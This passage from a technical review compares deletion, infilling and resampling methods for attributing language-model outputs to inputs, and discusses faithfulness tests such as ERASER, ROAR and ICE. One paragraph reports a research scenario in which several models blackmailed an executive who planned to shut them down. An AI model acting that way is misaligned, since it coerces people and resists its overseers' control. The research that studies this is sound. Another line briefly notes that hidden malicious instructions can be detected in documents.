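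Deleting an instruction causes a different problem. Removing the sentence "respond only with 'true' or 'false'" may lower the probability of "true" because the model would now begin its answer with a full sentence, even though the information in the document has not changed.

A model may also answer from memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that context attribution should then credit no part of the prompt. Low scores for every sentence can therefore suggest that the response did not come from the document, but they can also occur because the document repeats the answer. Deleting the whole document at once helps to separate the two cases. If the response becomes improbable, it depended on the document, and the sentences were redundant. If it stays probable, the model could have produced it from memory or guessed it from the question, though it may still have read the answer from the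 document.

### How far models agree about deletions

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked whether one model's deletion scores can explain another model. They compared 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages. They deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds of "true" against "false". They repeated this with 10,000 randomly sampled single words.

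The table gives the median squared correlation (r²) over pairs of models. The last two rows cover only models whose internals the researchers could inspect.

| What the two models agree on | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds on the full prompt | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Deletion scores | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| How far a deletion moves the model's final internal vector | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| How directly that movement points towards an answer | 0.201 | 0.019 |

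For sentences, the median agreement between pairs of models was 0.451, well above the 0.175 expected by chance, which was estimated by shuffling the scores. Repeating the measurements gave an agreement of at least 0.913, so measurement noise alone doesn't explain the much lower agreement between models. Agreement ranged from 0.031 for the worst pair to 0.826 for two closely related 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

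Chlenski and colleagues conclude that models often agree on the answer but disagree on the reasons. Part of that contrast comes from pooling questions whose answer is "true" with those whose answer is "false". Two competent models both give high log-odds in the first group and low log-odds in the second, which raises their agreement on predictions even if their differences in confidence within each group are unrelated. Among the "true" questions, agreement was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for deletion scores. The gap disappeared among the "false" questions, where agreement was 0.407 for predictions and 0.429 for deletion scores.

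If deleting a word produced unnatural text, each model's prediction would change, but in an arbitrary direction. This could explain the drop from 0.451 to 0.168, and it fits the last row of the table. The drop could also occur because a randomly chosen word in a passage usually has little to do with the answer, so its true score is close to zero and small accidental effects can dominate the correlation. Two models may also rely on different words. Chlenski and colleagues did not compare deletion with natural replacements, so their experiment cannot separate these explanations. They warn that deletions may have unintended side effects by moving inputs away from the training distribution, and suggest trying edits that preserve meaning.

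Even when agreement is low, a word's score can still be right for the model that produced it, but it should be checked before being used to explain a different model. For sentences, using one model's explanation for another can work when one sentence carries most of the evidence. Among the third of prompts where a sentence most strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential passage sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap and 29% for chance. On the remaining prompts, Qwen succeeded 47% of the time.

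Using a small model's scores in place of a large model's can also save computation. *AttriBoT* does this and reports that smaller models reproduce the large model's scores less faithfully.

### Finding the important sentences in fewer runs

Leave-one-out on a document with 98 sentences takes 99 runs. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, often needs about a third as many:

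1. Choose a random subset of the sentences, with every subset equally likely, and delete the rest.
2. Calculate the probability of the original response and convert it to log-odds.
3. Repeat this 32 times or more.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the log-odds by adding up one number for each sentence present. These numbers are the scores.

ContextCite is close to LIME but gives every subset the same weight. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, it scores 98 sentences using 32 runs. Normally, 32 measurements cannot determine 98 numbers. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the scores and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This works if only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was typical. In the Antarctica example, two sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and 32 runs were enough to fit the formula well.

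Random subsets also help when two sentences state the same fact, where leave-one-out gives both a score near zero. ContextCite's subsets omit the second sentence half the time, and the first one matters only in those subsets. Each sentence therefore gets a score of about half the effect of deleting both, before the LASSO penalty.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on questions and news summaries with Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. They deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the response's log-probability fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. When they hid malicious instructions in documents, ContextCite gave those instructions the highest score more than 95% of the time.

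ContextCite achieves these savings with less natural inputs. Each run deletes about half the document, so an argument may lose its premises or a story may lose its main character. The scores describe how much a sentence matters across many such fragments, which may differ from the effect of removing it from the full text.

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier results to choose each subset. Bandit methods are named after the problem of a gambler deciding which slot machines to keep playing. The method estimates each sentence's contribution and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. In every round, it draws a plausible value for each contribution, keeps the sentences with positive draws, and runs the model on them. It then updates its estimates using the average log-probability of the response's tokens. A sentence that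 clearly helps is kept in almost every round, while an uncertain one is kept only in some.

The table shows how far the response's log-probability fell when Pan and colleagues deleted the top-scoring sentence. Each method had 40 runs of Llama 3.1 8B. SHAP estimates Shapley values.

| Texts | Bandit | SHAP | ContextCite | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.429 | 0.024 |
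| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.358 | 0.073 |
| TyDi QA (questions about Wikipedia articles) | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.429 | 0.069 |

Pan and colleagues report using up to 30% fewer model runs. The comparison with ContextCite is slightly uneven, because the bandit method and SHAP learn from log-probabilities, which the test also measures, while ContextCite learns from log-odds. The researchers also warn that the bandit method can settle on a poor solution. This could happen when two sentences state the same fact. Once both look helpful, the method seldom removes both at once, which is the only test that shows how much the fact matters.

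### Estimating every deletion together

Liaw and colleagues take a different approach and estimate all the leave-one-out scores at the same time. They give each token a weight w between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the token alone and 1 removes it. In every attention layer, a token's output is then

output = Σ (1 − wⱼ) exp(aⱼ) uⱼ / Σ (1 − wⱼ) exp(aⱼ)

where aⱼ is the attention score for token j and uⱼ is the vector that it contributes. Setting wⱼ to 1 removes token j from both sums. This is attention masking rather than deletion in the strict sense, so the scores leave out any effect of closing the gap.

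The response's log-probability is now a smooth function of the weights, so a Taylor series can express the effect of raising one weight from 0 to 1 as a sum of terms based on the slope at 0, the curvature at 0, and higher derivatives. A single backward pass gives the slope for every token. The curvatures are harder to compute because they form a table H with one row and one column per token, and only the diagonal entries describe the removal of a single token.

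A randomized method recovers the diagonal of H without building the table. Suppose there are two tokens and H has the rows (4, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying H by a list of random signs takes roughly as much computation as a few ordinary runs.

| Random signs | H times the signs | Result times the signs again |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (5, 3) | (5, 3) |
| (1, −1) | (3, −1) | (3, 1) |

The last column averages to (4, 2), the diagonal of H, because the entries that link different tokens cancel out. Liaw and colleagues use complex random numbers instead of signs, which lets them treat the higher-order terms in the same way. They call the procedure sketching. For the few tokens with the most uncertain estimates, they also calculate exact scores by removing each one.

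The number of model evaluations needed for an error of about ε grows in proportion to √log(1/ε) / ε and does not depend on the length of the prompt. Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do fundamentally better. For ε = 0.01, the expression is about 215, which must be multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify, so the method can only be worthwhile on long prompts. Each evaluation also takes longer than an ordinary run.

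The guarantee assumes stability, which means that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. Specifically, for every number B, the combined size of the coefficients of order r must be at most α(B)/Bʳ, where α(B) does not grow with the prompt. The evidence that real models satisfy this comes from one prompt (the 12 news items) and one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. The estimated coefficients shrank over the first four orders, but only after the researchers set aside the item with the answer and scored it exactly. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that 12 ordinary deletions might have been faster.

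Sketching is not strictly discrete while it estimates the scores, because no text corresponds to a token that is 10% absent. Harbecke objected to gradients because a model's behaviour between texts may be unrelated to its behaviour on real ones. But if stability holds, the estimate must be close to the effect of complete removal, and two models with identical outputs after every removal must get nearly identical scores. Anyone with access to the model can also check a score by masking the token completely. The objection therefore becomes a practical question of how large the error is.

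### Steps in a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The simplest way to test which steps matter is to delete one and keep the rest. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tried this, and also replaced steps with repetitions of "Let me think...". Neither experiment revealed much about which steps were important. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since a model can recover the answer from the other steps.

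*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) still uses fixed text, but follows the links between steps. It finds the reasoning sentence whose removal makes the answer least predictable, then the earlier sentence whose removal makes that sentence least predictable, and so on back to the source document. This traces a single path, so it can miss a second line of reasoning that would have led to the same answer.

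In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) regenerate the text instead of deleting a sentence. They cut off the reasoning just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times, keeping only the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning. They also generate 100 continuations that include the original sentence. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets' distributions of final answers.

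A step can matter by changing what the model does next, and regenerating everything after it captures that effect. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four to get 20, but the leading 6 needs only three binary digits, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching 19 rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer, missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the calculation.

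Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 pieces of reasoning by a 14-billion-parameter model on ten mathematics problems. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step scored higher than calculations or recalled facts. The pieces averaged 144 sentences, so scoring one takes about 14,400 continuations, or about 100 for each sentence.

Bogdan and colleagues also masked attention to each sentence and measured the effect on later ones. The results agreed only weakly with resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because masking measures direct effects while resampling also includes indirect ones. They list as a limitation that masking forces the model to process out-of-distribution information.

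Resampling resembles infilling and has a similar weakness. If the model nearly always writes the same step again, the continuations hardly differ from the original and the step seems unimportant. Keeping only the continuations that replace the step with a different one corrects this, but if 95 of 100 restate the step, the score depends on the other five.

The model may also return to the discarded idea later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore resamples again whenever the idea reappears, and counts the attempts needed to keep it out. The paper applies this to a scenario in which a model managing a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In cases where four models chose blackmail, statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision (a divergence of 0.001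 to 0.003). Planning statements had larger effects, but this is partly built into the measure, since reasoning that never mentions a plan to blackmail will seldom end in blackmail.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether unnatural edits distort the results. They inserted sentences expressing thoughts such as doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning. Some came from outside, either handwritten or taken from other reasoning, and the model itself had produced the others at that point. The outside sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail, while the model's own sentences reduced it by up to 100% for some types of thought. The outside sentences had no visible effect on the text immediately after them in 25% to 28% of cases, compared with 11% for the model's own. Unnatural text can therefore make a step look less important than it is, because the model ignores or corrects the inserted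 text. The model's own sentences may also have worked better because they addressed the details of the situation.

Another of their experiments shows that a prompt sentence can still influence a model's answer after it is removed. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and selected 40 cases in which the model followed a wrong hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint, kept the first part of the reasoning, and let the model continue. The more of the original reasoning they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Deleting the hint while keeping the finished reasoning fixed would miss this influence, because the hint had already shaped the reasoning.

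## Whether faithfulness tests can decide between removal methods

Researchers usually judge attribution scores with faithfulness tests, which remove the highest-scoring words and measure how much the model's output changes. Such a test needs a removal method of its own, and that choice can determine which scores come out best.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

Two common tests come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Let R be the set of words that an explanation marks as most important, and let f be the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text x. Then

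comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

An explanation does well if its comprehensiveness is high, meaning the model needed the chosen words, and its sufficiency is low, meaning those words alone keep the model confident. Suppose a classifier gives the invented review "Not dull, never boring" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and two explanations choose different pairs of words.

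| Words chosen | Output without them | Comprehensiveness | Output on them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not", "dull" | 0.90 ("never boring") | 0 | 0.90 ("not dull") | 0 |
| "not", "never" | 0.05 ("dull, boring") | 0.85 | 0.50 ("not never") | 0.40 |

The second pair scores better on comprehensiveness, and the first scores better on sufficiency. Both results are correct, since one intact phrase is enough for a positive prediction, and both phrases depend on their negations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

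A deletion curve shows a model's output as words are deleted one at a time, starting with the word that has the highest attribution score. A smaller area under the curve is better. If the model gives "not dull, never boring" 0.90 and "dull, never boring" 0.60, deleting "not" and then "never" produces outputs of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.05, an average height of 0.52. Deleting "not" and then "dull" produces 0.90, 0.60 and 0.90, an average of 0.80.

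Researchers still use these tests for large language models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for example, measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency with the top 10% to 50% of tokens.

### Tests that share a removal method with the scores

If an explanation selects a single word i, its comprehensiveness is f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ), which is also the word's leave-one-out score. No method can therefore beat deletion scores when the test deletes the word, because the word with the highest deletion score also has the highest comprehensiveness. This is true whatever the reason for the change in output. Harbecke and Alt's hypothetical classifier labels all ungrammatical text as negative, so "a" in "It's a masterpiece." has a deletion score of 0.85. Its comprehensiveness is also 0.85, even though the score reflects only broken grammar. When an explanation selects several words, deletion scores are no longer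 guaranteed to do best, but they still have an advantage.

The same circularity affects other tests, including one that checks whether a text's scores add up to the total change in the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to have this property, such as Shapley values, pass trivially.

Pham and colleagues measured the bias with two versions of the deletion curve. One deletes tokens, and the other replaces each with the word BERT predicts as most likely. Both stop after a fifth of the tokens. The table gives the area under the curve for BERT classifiers, where lower is better.

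| Texts | What the test does | Infilling scores | Deletion scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Deletes | 0.4732 | 0.4241 |
| Film reviews | Replaces | 0.4922 | 0.5065 |
| Sentence pairs | Deletes | 0.3912 | 0.2506 |
| Sentence pairs | Replaces | 0.2816 | 0.3328 |

Each method scores best when the test removes words in the same way as the method does, which helps to explain Kim and colleagues' original result for infilling. The pattern on film reviews was the same when RoBERTa supplied the replacement words instead of BERT.

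The two tests have different scales, so deletion's larger winning margins do not make it the overall winner. On film reviews, Pham and colleagues also tested scores based on zero erasure and the unknown token. Results for all four methods fell within 0.014 of each other when the test replaced words, and within 0.049 when it deleted them.

### The same tests on adapted models

A test result also depends on how the model reacts to gaps. Hase and colleagues compared ordinary BERT classifiers with ones given counterfactual training on texts with gaps. They used attention masking to remove tokens, and averaged comprehensiveness over removing 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and sufficiency over keeping the same shares.

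One of their explanation methods, random search, draws random sets of words, calculates the test result for each, and keeps the best set. The table gives the method's comprehensiveness in percentage points.

| Dataset | Ordinary models | Adapted models |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 42.81 | 26.48 |
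| FEVER (fact checking) | 32.47 | 18.84 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 35.29 | 22.19 |

The largest fall is 24.16 points, on BoolQ. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar gaps make it easier to find a set of words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. Another possible cause is that an adapted model can learn to guess the answer from the question and what remains of the passage, so its confidence falls less.

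Sufficiency on SNLI rose from −1.54 for ordinary models to 15.38 for adapted ones. The negative value means ordinary models were slightly more confident about the chosen fragments than about the full text, much as Feng and colleagues found with input reduction. The adapted models were less confident about the fragments than about the full text.

Adaptation changed how some explanation methods ranked. If it had shifted every result by the same amount, the tests could still have ranked the methods correctly. Anchors, one of the methods affected, looks for a set of words that nearly always keeps the prediction the same. On SNLI, its sufficiency score was better than LIME's for ordinary models (11.93 against 20.00, where lower is better) but worse for adapted models (30.96 against 27.08). The margins of error are about two points, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

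Random search beat most of the established methods. It had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points, although LIME had higher comprehensiveness in several. Only Parallel Local Search, which starts from several random sets and keeps any small change that improves the test result, consistently beat random search.

Both search methods can try hundreds of sets of words and report the one that scores best on the test, while LIME chooses words without using the test. The sets they find do have the measured effect on the model. But many other sets may have nearly the same effect, so a high score does not show that the remaining words matter less.

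### Removing words and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a test that makes the gaps familiar. It is called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Score the parts of every training and test example.
2. Remove the highest-scoring share of each example.
3. Train a new model on the altered training data and measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
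4. Repeat with parts chosen at random.

Removing the inputs that a good explanation ranks as important should lower the retrained model's accuracy more than removing random inputs does. Hooker and colleagues developed this test for images. Their classifier had an accuracy of 76.68% on intact photographs and 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of each image with a uniform colour. Retraining on such images raised the accuracy to 63.53%, so more than four fifths of the original loss was due to unfamiliar input and not to missing information.

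The retraining test that Pham and colleagues used on film reviews is a form of ROAR. The table gives its leave-one-out results as the average accuracy of five retrained classifiers, where lower accuracy is better.

| Words removed | Method | Deletion scores | Infilling scores | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Deleted | 74.6% | 76.2% | 89.2% |
| 20% | Deleted | 68.9% | 70.1% | 87.8% |
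| 30% | Deleted | 67.9% | 66.5% | 85.6% |
| 10% | Replaced | 76.8% | 77.4% | 89.4% |
| 20% | Replaced | 72.0% | 71.6% | 88.2% |
| 30% | Replaced | 67.6% | 67.7% | 85.2% |

Both kinds of score beat random choice by 12 to 19 points, and neither does consistently better when the test removes words the same way the score does. Only the difference in the first row is significant (p = 0.037), and six independent comparisons would produce at least one result that strong by chance about one time in five. So ROAR provides no good reason to prefer either method for leave-one-out.

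The main objection to ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests a different model from the one that produced the scores. They reply that if accuracy falls, the removed parts were very likely informative to the original model. But accuracy may not fall even when the explanation is correct. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier relied on header words such as "Posting". If a test removed those words, a new classifier could learn the topic from the rest of each post, and ROAR might rate the correct explanation no better than chance.

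Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, illustrate redundancy between words with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Masking "great" removes the most important word, but the second sentence still shows that the review is positive. Their version of ROAR, Recursive ROAR, removes some words, retrains the model, scores the remaining words again and removes more. On a set of medical records about diabetes, only this version showed that gradient scores were better than random. Repeated scoring deals with redundancy, but each round explains a newly retrained model, which takes the test further from the original model.

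A retrained model can also learn the label from what was removed. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes image models that learn to predict the class from the pattern of missing pixels. Something similar could happen with text. Suppose the words "funny but slow" appear in both positive and negative reviews, and a test removes the word that most supports each review's label. Positive reviews keep "but slow" and negative ones keep "funny but". A new classifier could learn that "slow" signals a positive review, and its high accuracy would count against an explanation that had found the right words. This may be why accuracy in Pham and colleagues' test of ordinary LIME was higher with 30% of the words deleted than with 20%.

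A good ROAR result does not prove faithfulness either. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered the attribution scores for images without using the model or the data, so the changes could not add information about how the model worked. The changes often improved the ROAR results anyway, apparently because blurry patterns of removal score better on the test.

### Comparing explanations with random words

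Removing most of a text usually lowers a model's confidence whichever words go, so a large fall means little by itself. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compare each explanation with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. Their framework, ICE (short for Intervention-Consistent Explanation), keeps the top-scoring fifth of the tokens, removes the rest and calculates

retention = (output on the kept tokens − output on an empty input) / (output on the full text − output on an empty input)

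In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and an empty input 0.50. An explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting every other word lowers the probability to 0.72, so the retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. If this is higher than the retention for 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%.

ICE then repeats the test with infilling, replacing the other tokens with ones from other texts. The model now receives "gorgeous a seductive an". Retention falls to 0.39 and the win rate falls to 68%. Chance would give a win rate of 50%, and Basu and Chakraborty count anything above 55% as positive evidence of faithfulness.

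The experiment used seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and up to 500 examples from each of four English datasets. Because the explanations came from attention weights and gradients, the experiment shows how the removal method affects a faithfulness test, but not whether deletion or infilling produces better attribution scores.

For attention, changing the removal method moved the win rate across the 55% threshold in five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset.

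| Model | Texts | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Short film reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | Short film reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2 2.6B | News topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Long film reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |

The first three changes are six to eight points. Basu and Chakraborty report margins of error of roughly two to six points for other win rates, so some of these reversals could be noise. The two Llama changes are much too large to be noise. The 44-point gap for Llama 3.2 turns an apparently faithful explanation into one that does worse than random choice. In the other 23 combinations, both removal methods gave results on the same side of the threshold.

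With deletion, the explanations did worse than random in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method. Fourteen of the 18 were gradient explanations. About half of the 18 had win rates between 45% and 50%, close to chance, but others clearly failed, such as GPT-2's gradients on sentence pairs, which had a win rate of 29.5%. In one review, gradients for Llama 3.1 selected "a" but not "gorgeous", "witty" or "seductive", and did worse than every random set.

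These failures would be easy to miss without random sets. In a separate experiment on the written reasoning of ten large models, Basu and Chakraborty compared ICE with ordinary comprehensiveness in 120 cases. The two measures disagreed in 53 cases, and in 49 of those only ordinary comprehensiveness was favourable. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.86, but the win rate was 20%.

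Random sets control for damage only if they damage the text about as much as the chosen words do. In one experiment on short reviews, the win rate of GPT-2's attention scores was 59.8% with deletion but 12.9% with the unknown token as a placeholder. Basu and Chakraborty say that placeholders produce degenerate outputs in such models. ICE also counts ties as losses, so if a text full of placeholders leads to the same output whichever words remain, the win rate will be far below 50% even though the random sets are no better.

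### Counting the words an editor has to change

The rewriting test by Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh avoids gaps altogether. They trained the second language model, the editor, to restore texts with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked, given each text's label. The test then has four steps:

1. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores.
2. Ask the editor to fill the gaps so that the text fits the label the classifier considered second most likely.
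3. Run the classifier on the rewritten text.
4. If its label has not changed, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

To check the test, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the attribution methods by how few changes each needed, using three editors and four other ways of removing words, including deletion. For the Gemma model trained on the task, all seven gave similar rankings. For the instruction-tuned version, only the three editors agreed closely. They think the other rankings differed because the altered texts were out-of-distribution for that model.

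Agreement between editors is encouraging, but the editors had the same kind of training and could share a bias. An editor can also change a label by adding evidence instead of removing it. If an explanation selects "very" in "very funny", the editor can write "not funny", which could change the label even if "very" contributed little to the original prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh mention the related risk that the editor may exploit shortcuts the classifier uses.

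The test does not always separate good explanations from random ones. For the instruction-tuned model on news articles, no attribution method consistently beat random scores. A text whose label never changes counts as 50%, which also shrinks the differences between scores. The study cannot show whether deletion or infilling gives better scores, because it used zero vectors for leave-one-out and did not include input marginalization.

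### Removing the same amount of text

Some tests can also give an explanation a better result because it keeps more text. In Zhao and Shan's tests, a token's score sets its probability of being kept, so a method that gives high scores to most tokens keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan measured this on long film reviews with Llama. Random token scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. On the test of how well the kept words preserve the output, where higher is better, random scores got 0.132 and integrated gradients got 0.089. Random scores also beat every other method except Huang and Chan's own, which kept 62 words.

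Their correction raises a method's scores to a power α, chosen to make the average equal a fixed target. Suppose four tokens have scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.29, and the target is 0.45. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.45. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected share of the text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly fixes the number of tokens that each explanation method may alter.

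After the correction, attribution methods beat random scores mainly when the test aimed to keep more than half of the text. Huang and Chan do not know whether the models needed more context to do the task or whether the attribution methods had ranked the top words in the wrong order. Either way, tests that keep only a small share of the text may be poor at detecting good explanations.

Removing equal amounts does not guarantee equal damage. The version of the test that removes important words divides the change in the output by the change from setting the whole prompt's embeddings to zero. On BoolQ, random scores got 1.888 with Llama, so partial removal changed the output nearly twice as much as complete removal. Deleting a word such as "not" can legitimately reverse an answer, but random removal would rarely pick out such words consistently, so the model was probably also reacting to the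 damage. Huang and Chan acknowledge that their altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

### An argument against removal tests for large language models

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that tests based on altered inputs are unreliable for large language models. They are discussing self-explanations, in which a model describes in words why it gave an answer, but most of their reasons apply to attribution scores too:

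- The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.
- Tiny edits, such as removing a comma, can change an answer.
- A model can ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training. It may still predict a sentiment after every word expressing one has gone.
- Unnatural text can cause a model to refuse to answer.

Researchers can deal with the first problem by reading the model's probabilities directly or, if they have no access to them, by sampling many responses. Random edits of the same size, as in ICE, show how much of a change is due to the model's general sensitivity to edits. Subtracting the output on an empty input removes the part of the answer that the model would give with no text.

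In discussing answers from memory, Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that an unchanged prediction can be evidence against an explanation. If the model gives the same answer without the words an explanation marks as important, those words may not have been the real reason for the answer. The exception is redundant text. Removing "not dull" from "Not dull, never boring" leaves the prediction unchanged, even if the classifier used both phrases.

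If deleting words makes a model refuse to answer, the probability of its original answer falls sharply and the comprehensiveness score is misleadingly high. Comparing the result with random deletions corrects for this only if they cause refusals equally often. This is a good reason to add controls and inspect the model's responses, but not to abandon removal tests.

Shanklin and colleagues argue more generally that we should expect tests to disagree, because requiring an explanation to represent a model accurately leaves several choices open. These include what the explanation claims about the model and which comparisons bear on that claim. They say the intended use has to justify these choices. Their example is the notice US lenders must send to people they turn down for credit, giving the principal reasons for the decision. The notice's form and legal purpose support some choices of test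 but leave others unresolved.

The same reasoning applies to removal methods. Deletion and infilling measure different things, so the choice between them in a test should depend on the intended use. Pham and colleagues' contradictory results can then both be correct, but neither shows which scores better identify the words a model relied on.

### A fair comparison of deletion and infilling

Testing that last claim requires texts whose correct answer is already known. Madsen, Meade and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers added artificial clues to real datasets and checked whether attribution methods detected them. The reviewers consider this the most valid of the alternatives to ROAR that they reviewed, but warn that a model may behave very differently on texts without an added clue.

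To compare removal methods, a researcher could train a classifier on reviews in which a made-up word indicates the label. Swapping that word for a made-up word that indicates the opposite label would confirm that the classifier relies on it, without leaving a gap in the text. The researcher could then check how often deletion scores and infilling scores rank the planted word first. This check removes no words, so it favours neither method.

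The choice of clue could still bias the result. Because infilling gives predictable words low scores, clues in fixed phrases would favor deletion and clues placed at random would favor infilling. The experiment would need both kinds of clue, as well as some texts with two redundant clues, which leave-one-out tends to miss.

For ordinary texts, where nobody knows the right answer, the best available check is to test both kinds of score with both removal methods on the model in use. Every explanation should remove the same number of words and be compared with removing random sets of that size. Pham and colleagues tested both kinds of score with both removal methods but reported random baselines only for retrained models. Basu and Chakraborty used random baselines on unmodified models but tested attention and gradients instead. Combining the two designs would show whether either kind of score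 beats the other even when the test uses the other's removal method.
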